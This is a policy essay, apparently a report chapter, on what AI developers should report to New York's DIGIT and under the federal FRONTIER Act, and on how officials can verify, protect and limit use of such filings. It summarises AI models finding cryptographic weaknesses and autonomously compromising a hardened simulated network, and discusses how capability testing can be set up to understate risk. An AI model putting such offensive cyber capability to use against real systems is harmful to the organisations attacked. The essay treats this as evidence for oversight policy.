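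On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had independently found weaknesses in cryptographic protocols, and that these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had "promptly reported these weaknesses to the US government", according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* adds that the companies withheld their testing methods and the dates of the discoveries. The technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that there was a new and valid discovery, according to Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

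A good form would have asked about this, since Kolt and colleagues had put the compromise of cryptographic systems on their list two years earlier. But the question probably would not have brought the news any sooner. If the companies did report promptly, a quarterly form would have been slower, and a 15-day deadline might have made no difference. Outsiders cannot measure the delay without the dates.

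The stronger argument for a mandatory question is that some developers might not call the government voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI had good reasons to call, including a close relationship with the government and, in Anthropic's case, the memory of what happened in June. A developer such as Ardwell, the robot maker, might not know whom to call, or might keep quiet until it had protected its own systems.

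Another difficulty is that a form listing dangerous capabilities would probably not have included proving theorems. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, The Decoder reported. According to GeekRadar, an internal OpenAI model also disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shapes of spaces, in papers dated 4 December. Modern cryptography depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly, so an official who knew in the spring how good these models were at mathematics would have had reason to worry about encryption.

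A broader question would have been more useful here. Officials could use the form to ask for the most capable model that anyone at the company uses, the date when staff first used it, and the tasks on which it clearly outperforms the company's best public model. OpenAI would have had to disclose a large gap in mathematics while the model was still internal. Officials would have learned from the answer that the public models were a poor guide to what the company had, though they could not have used it to predict the attacks on cryptography.

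Some of these discoveries are also unusually easy to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can verify the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A small improvement on a known attack, such as the AES result, is harder to check. A computer can check a formal proof of it, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. So a form should ask for working code where it exists.

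### How a true answer can mislead

A test result depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a certain network on each independent attempt. The chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, in ten attempts and 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%, in a hundred. Quillon could make ten attempts, all of which fail, and truthfully report that the model had never broken in, even though an attacker who made a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed.

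The length of each attempt matters as much as the number of attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, let Claude Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens on each simulated attack. The model's performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. To interpret a score, a reader therefore needs to know the token limit, the tools the testers gave the model, and whether its safeguards were on.

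Different tests can also give different impressions of the same model. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, its own label for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 39% of hard ones and none in the top "Elite" category. A developer that wanted to sound reassuring could emphasize the Elite result without saying anything false.

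Models also improve after the developer has filed, even without further training, as customers and staff connect them to new tools, write better instructions and let them work for longer. A rule that required a new filing only after more training would not cover these improvements, so the EU code's mention of tools and computing time is valuable.

Test results can also overstate a model's capabilities. A developer might test its model against a network with no defenders and report a success that would be much harder to repeat against a real company, so the form should require developers to state what the test left out.

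### How quickly an entry goes out of date

A register entry on capabilities may soon be out of date, judging by the AI Security Institute's cyber results. In December 2025 the British government published the institute's review of two years of testing. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models succeeded at about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 9% in 2023, and one model had completed a task that would normally need up to ten years of experience.

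In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat a small, weakly defended simulated company network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI then spent five months building a much harder one, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. On 1 December AISI announced that two models released that year had done so.

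Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separate systems for ordinary staff, management and researchers. AISI planted no way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to take control of the research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

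A test with a smaller token budget could easily have missed this ability. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50, which at the same price per token means more than 20 million tokens. A tester who stopped each run at 10 million, the limit AISI had set for some older models, would probably have recorded 12 failures.

These results have limits, because AISI turned off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Even so, an official who relied on an entry from April would have badly underestimated what the leading companies had by December.

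AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long the same tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

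At 4.7 months per doubling, the best models could handle tasks about 1.6 times as long after three months, 2.4 times after six months, 5.9 times after a year and 34 times over New York's two-year renewal period. The trend is unlikely to hold that exactly, but a capability entry probably needs updating at least quarterly, with a deadline of days or weeks for reporting serious findings.

### Why officials need tests of their own

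A claim that a model can do something is much easier to verify than a claim that it can't. Quillon can prove that its model is able to break into a system by showing an official a successful break-in, but failed attempts don't prove that the model is unable to, since another hundred attempts or better tools might change the result. Engadget quotes AISI as saying that the two OpenAI models' abilities "likely exceed what we have shared". Officials should treat a reported success as fairly firm evidence of what a model can do, and a reported failure as the result of one set of tests.

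Kolt and colleagues recommended penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and independent auditors to help detect it. An auditor could compare Quillon's answer with its test logs and see whether the company had left out a success. That would catch a dishonest filing, but someone else would have to test the model to find an ability that Quillon's testers had missed.

The computing for such a test can be cheap. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at $168 each cost about $2,000. It is more expensive to design a test that is hard enough and to hire people who can tell a real break-in from a mistake in the setup. AISI had help from the NCSC and an American security company, and still made an error that gave the models a head start. An office as small as DIGIT couldn't do this itself soon, but it could pay a specialist or ask the federal testers at CAISI for help.

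The office would also need access to the model, which a filing doesn't provide. The European Commission can compel access in some circumstances, while AISI and CAISI have mostly relied on developers' cooperation. With access, officials could repeat only one test in ten, chosen at random after the company had filed, and still give developers a strong reason to describe their methods accurately.

If New York added a capability question, Quillon might report in its filing in the first days of August that its model had broken into three of five well-defended test networks, given 20 attempts at each, with safeguards off and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. It might also report that 400 employees had access to the model and that nobody had yet tested it on industrial control systems. Within an afternoon, an official could ask for the logs of the three successes and find out who the 400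 employees were.

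## What happens to the information after it is filed

If Quillon reports in August that its model can break into company networks, the attorney general, federal agencies, reporters, competitors and hackers may all want to read the filing. Who can read it depends largely on which part of the law required it.

### Who can read a filing in New York

Developers send their reports to DIGIT through a secure portal, Infobae reported. The New York State Senate's text of the law requires DIGIT to take "all reasonable precautions" to restrict internal-use reports to authorised staff. This duty doesn't cover incident reports or disclosure statements, though DIGIT can restrict access to those too.

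DIGIT may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with "other governmental entities", and must consider sending them to the attorney general. It may first weigh the risk to trade secrets or national security, but it isn't required to do that or to tell the developer. The recipients don't have to be New York agencies, so Quillon's summary could go to the Commerce Department or to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York exempts shared reports from its own public-records law, but it can't exempt them from federal or Californian law.

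The public gets much less from DIGIT. It can see the list of registered developers and, from 2028, the office's yearly report will include anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. With perhaps six developers on the list, readers may easily guess which one had an incident. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the state's November announcement didn't name the companies that had registered and that the portal is behind a login.

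### What a reporter could obtain

Suppose that in February a reporter asks the New York Department of Financial Services for everything Quillon has filed. Under the department's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, she can send the request by online form, email or post. The department refuses to release the incident reports and internal-use summaries, because the AI law exempts both from the state's Freedom of Information Law. The exemption for the summaries cites section 1421, although the duty to send them is in section 1422, but a court would probably overlook the error.

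The disclosure statement has no exemption of its own. The law keeps contact details off the published list, but it doesn't address requests for the rest of the statement, so the general exemptions apply. These cover trade secrets, information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position, and unwarranted invasions of personal privacy.

Quillon should therefore ask for protection from disclosure when it files. The New York Department of Financial Services' *Request for Information Regarding Buy Now Pay Later Activities*, which concerned a different law, let respondents mark passages to withhold. The department expected to claim every applicable exemption and to tell respondents about any request for those passages. A company that has marked its filing normally gets ten business days to explain why the department should withhold it.

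The explanation has to be specific. In 2008 New York's highest court ordered the release of figures that car insurers had filed with the department's predecessor on how many policies they sold in each postal area. The insurers had not offered enough evidence of the competitive harm they predicted.

Quillon would have the same difficulty with its list of owners. It would have to show how naming an investor would help a competitor, which is hard if the investor has already announced the deal. Individual shareholders could cite privacy. Ownership details therefore have some protection, but less certain protection than incident reports.

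The same uncertainty would affect a capability question on the registration form. Quillon could claim competitive injury, and officials could withhold an answer whose release might endanger someone's life or safety. Those arguments would probably succeed, but the department would have to make them for each request. DIGIT could instead ask the question in the quarterly internal-use report, where the special exemption would probably apply, but the form's duty to refile when the facts change would then not cover the answer.

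An exemption from public-records law doesn't keep a document out of a lawsuit. If the hospital sued Quillon over the November attack, its lawyers could ask the court to make Quillon hand over its own copies of what it filed. The department's bank examination reports have stronger protection, because under state banking law they can't be subpoenaed unless the superintendent agrees to release them. The AI law has no similar provision.

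### Confidentiality in the federal bill

Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, only staff with a "specific need to know" could read incident reports and internal-use summaries. This rule is stricter than New York's and covers more documents. But any state attorney general could opt in to receive the same reports, so dozens of other offices might hold copies. The under secretary would be allowed but not required to write rules for sending them securely.

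The bill's exemption from the federal Freedom of Information Act covers only the reports and supporting materials from the assessors that very large developers must hire. The bill does not specifically exempt registrations, incident reports or internal-use summaries.

Under the bill, a developer that redacts part of a published framework or transparency report would have to send the under secretary the full version, including whatever it removed to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity. Neither the need-to-know rule nor the special exemption covers these full versions, though they are some of the most sensitive papers filed.

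General federal law would still protect much of this material. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), a newspaper had requested data on how much each shop took in food stamps. The Supreme Court held that an agency can withhold commercial information that its owner customarily keeps private, at least when the government has promised to keep it private. The owner doesn't have to prove substantial competitive harm, so a list of private investors would probably be safer with the federal government than with New York. A federal employee who leaks a trade secret also commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

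### When a filing contains trade secrets

A company that must hand over valuable secrets may argue that the government has taken its property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerned pesticide registration. A company can't normally sell a pesticide in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency registers it, and it must first submit health and safety data. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million developing such data. In 1978 Congress let the agency publish much of the health and safety data and, subject to time limits and payment, use one company's data to judge a competitor's application.

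The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it filed:

- Until October 1972, the law didn't guarantee confidentiality, so Monsanto had no claim for data from that period.
- From then until the end of September 1978, the law promised to protect data that companies marked as trade secrets. If the agency later published that data or used it for a competitor, it might owe compensation.
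- After that, Monsanto knew the new terms when it filed. The Court wrote that such an exchange "can hardly be called a taking".

Even for data from the years of the promise, Monsanto couldn't stop the agency. It could only claim compensation afterwards.

A legislature should therefore set the confidentiality terms for AI developers before the first capability filing arrives. If New York promised to keep Quillon's answers secret and later published them, it might have to compensate the company for secrets that cost billions of dollars to develop. Quillon would have a much weaker claim to compensation if New York specified on the form from the start which answers officials could publish.

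A developer could still argue that it had no real choice. Monsanto got permission to sell pesticides in exchange for its data, but later courts have been reluctant to treat permission to do ordinary business as a government benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that selling raisins was not a special benefit for which farmers could be made to give up part of their crop. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies list each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish them, even though the companies knew the terms. A developer would compare running software to selling raisins, and New York would reply that a model able to attack networks is more like a pesticide.

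That dispute matters mainly if officials publish a trade secret or give it to a competitor. Peter Wills suggests that supervisors could pass good safety practices from one developer to another, which might be such a disclosure if the practice was a trade secret. But many capability results are unlikely to qualify as trade secrets once customers can run the model and see what it does.

### What a thief could take

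In January 2024 hackers broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system belonging to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Companies that kept dangerous chemicals had used it to report what they held, where they were vulnerable and how they guarded their sites. The hackers exploited a flaw in a remote-access product made by Ivanti and installed a program that let them return several times over two days.

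CISA found no evidence that the intruders had copied the files, which were encrypted, but it couldn't rule out unauthorised access. It notified the companies in June. Congress had let the programme's legal authority expire the previous July, so at the time of the intrusion the system still held these filings, six months after the government had lost the power to require them.

In 2016, hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which companies file documents with the SEC. They stole earnings announcements before publication, and traders who used them made more than $4 million. The SEC did not disclose the breach until September 2017.

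A thief who copied New York's current form would get some investors' names and a few phone numbers, which are useful mainly for fraudulent emails. A register of capabilities would be a better target because it might show which developer had the strongest attack model, which dangerous abilities nobody had tested for, and how well each company protected its weights. A foreign intelligence service could use that information to choose which company to steal from.

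Hackers can already attack the developers directly for this information, but a central register could let them take every developer's file in a single breach. As an invented example, suppose that each of six developers has an independent 5% chance each year of losing its file to thieves. On average, thieves would get 0.3 files a year, and the chance that they get all six in the same year would be 0.05^6, or one in 64 million. If the government also keeps a copy of all six files, with the same 5% chance of a breach, the average rises to nearly 0.6 and the chance of losing all six rises to about 5%. In practice the developers' risks aren't independent, because they use much of the same software, so thieves might get several files at once even without a register.

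### Keeping less, and keeping it apart

McKernon and colleagues wanted their short register to be "pragmatically confidential and secure", with the government running it directly and outsourcing little. But a government office still has to buy software, and the hackers got into the chemical system through a supplier's product. The proposal would also use the register to share information quickly across borders in an emergency, so more people would have copies.

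Officials can leave the most dangerous details with the developer. An official can decide what to ask next from a summary of the July result. The attack code that would prove the result is the least suitable thing to keep in a central file, but officials could watch Quillon run it at the company's offices.

The FRONTIER Act lets large developers require their outside auditors to read documents on the premises. Developers can also restrict copying and note-taking. If officials read documents under similar rules, the government would have no copy for a hacker to steal or a reporter to request.

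The drawback is that Quillon could alter a log after the official had left. She could guard against this by recording the log's hash, a short string of characters calculated from its contents. If Quillon changed even one entry, she would almost certainly get a different string when she came back in December and recalculated the hash.

DIGIT could store the findings it keeps on a computer with no internet connection and leave names and contacts on the ordinary system. It could also replace company names with code numbers, although with only six developers the details might still identify the company. Need-to-know rules protect less in an office as small as DIGIT, where almost everyone may need to know. Officials would lose little by deleting old entries, since capability findings go out of date quickly.

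### Private facts and public statements

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Courts object least when a company has to give facts to a regulator in confidence. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit ruled against a firm that had refused to give the SEC a list of its shareholdings. The court treated confidential reporting to the SEC as an ordinary part of regulation, and did not decide whether the list could be published.

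Compelled public statements are harder to defend, especially on political subjects. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar content, and the reports were to be made public. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional because it made companies express views on controversial questions. California agreed in February 2025 not to enforce that part.

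Keeping reports confidential doesn't always make a reporting duty constitutional. In another 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court considered a California children's privacy law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to give the assessment to the attorney general on request. The state would have kept the assessments confidential, but the court still found the duty probably unconstitutional because it made businesses give opinions about which speech was harmful. The court added that a duty to measure other kinds of risk and report them to the government might be acceptable.

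A question about capabilities can avoid this problem, because Quillon doesn't have to take a political position to report that its model broke into three of five test networks. It would have a better case against a question about whether its model spreads misinformation. New York's published frameworks and transparency reports are more vulnerable to challenge than its register, because developers have to publish their judgments about catastrophic risk.

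In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law took its trade secrets and forced it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued.

Opponents of registration may find a more useful argument in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities registered with the state to give it the names of their major donors in confidence. The Supreme Court struck the rule down 6–3. The state had hardly ever used the lists to start an investigation, and it hadn't seriously considered relying on subpoenas or audit letters instead. The attorney general's office had also mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential filings on its website.

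The case rested on donors' freedom of association, which investors in a business would struggle to claim. California was also collecting donors' names from tens of thousands of charities, most of which it would never investigate, whereas a question about capabilities would go to a handful of developers whose answers all matter. Even so, DIGIT would be wise to record each time a filing prompts a question it wouldn't otherwise have asked.

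A developer might instead challenge the ban on operating without a filing. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow even a system that requires developers to get approval before release, if the system has proper procedures. Registration should be easier to defend, because DIGIT can't refuse a complete filing.

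A registration requirement could still violate the First Amendment. In *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio village's requirement that people get a permit before knocking on doors to promote a cause, even though the permit was free and the village issued it routinely. The Court was protecting religious and political conversation between private citizens, and it would probably have less sympathy for a company planning a $140 million training run.

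### Officials with their own motives

Officials could also use a filing to put pressure on a company or to make money. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that in 2018 the head of the Department of Financial Services, which contains DIGIT, told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the gun lobby. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that such threats, if she made them, violated the First Amendment. An appeals court later dismissed the claim against her because the law hadn't been clear enough at the time.

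An official who disliked Quillon's politics could hint that its July result might reach the press or the attorney general. Such a threat would be hard for a company to prove, and it might prefer to give in.

Officials could also misuse the filed information for commercial gain. Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the Food and Drug Administration, used the agency's confidential records on drug applications to trade shares before it announced its decisions. He made more than $3 million and was sentenced to five years in prison in 2012. If Quillon were a listed company, an official could sell its shares after reading the July result.

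Congress has written strict purpose limits for another kind of report. Under a 2022 law on cyberattacks, companies that run critical infrastructure will have to report serious incidents to CISA. Officials may use the reports only for listed purposes, such as responding to threats, and regulators generally can't use them to take action against the company that reported. A rule like this lets companies be more candid, but it could stop DIGIT from penalising a developer for what its filing revealed. AI might be better suited to a narrower limit that lets officials use a filing to enforce safety laws, but not when deciding on contracts, taxes or unrelated investigations.

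An access log would record who opened each file and when. It deters misuse only if someone outside the office reads it, since the person with the most access may be the one misusing the files.

Court review works better against formal decisions than against hints and leaks. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could ask the federal district court in Washington to set aside a final emergency order as arbitrary. But the Secretary of Commerce could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and courts generally couldn't review it until a final order followed. The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but a claim that the Secretary had punished a critic by misusing a valid power might not qualify.

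| Safeguard | New York's law | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on which staff may read filings | Internal-use reports | Incident and internal-use reports |
| Special public-records exemption | Incident and internal-use reports | Assessors' reports and materials |
| Review on company premises | No | Outside auditors only |
| Separate storage for capability findings | No | No |
| Date for deleting old filings | No | No |
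| Limit on the purposes officials may use filings for | No | No |
| Log of who has read a filing | No | No |
| Court review | Under general state law | Special rules for emergency orders, otherwise general federal law |

DIGIT could adopt a log, separate storage and a deletion schedule without waiting for the legislature, as long as it followed the state's rules on keeping public records. It can't exempt capability answers from the Freedom of Information Law or limit what the attorney general does with them, so the legislature would have to do both.
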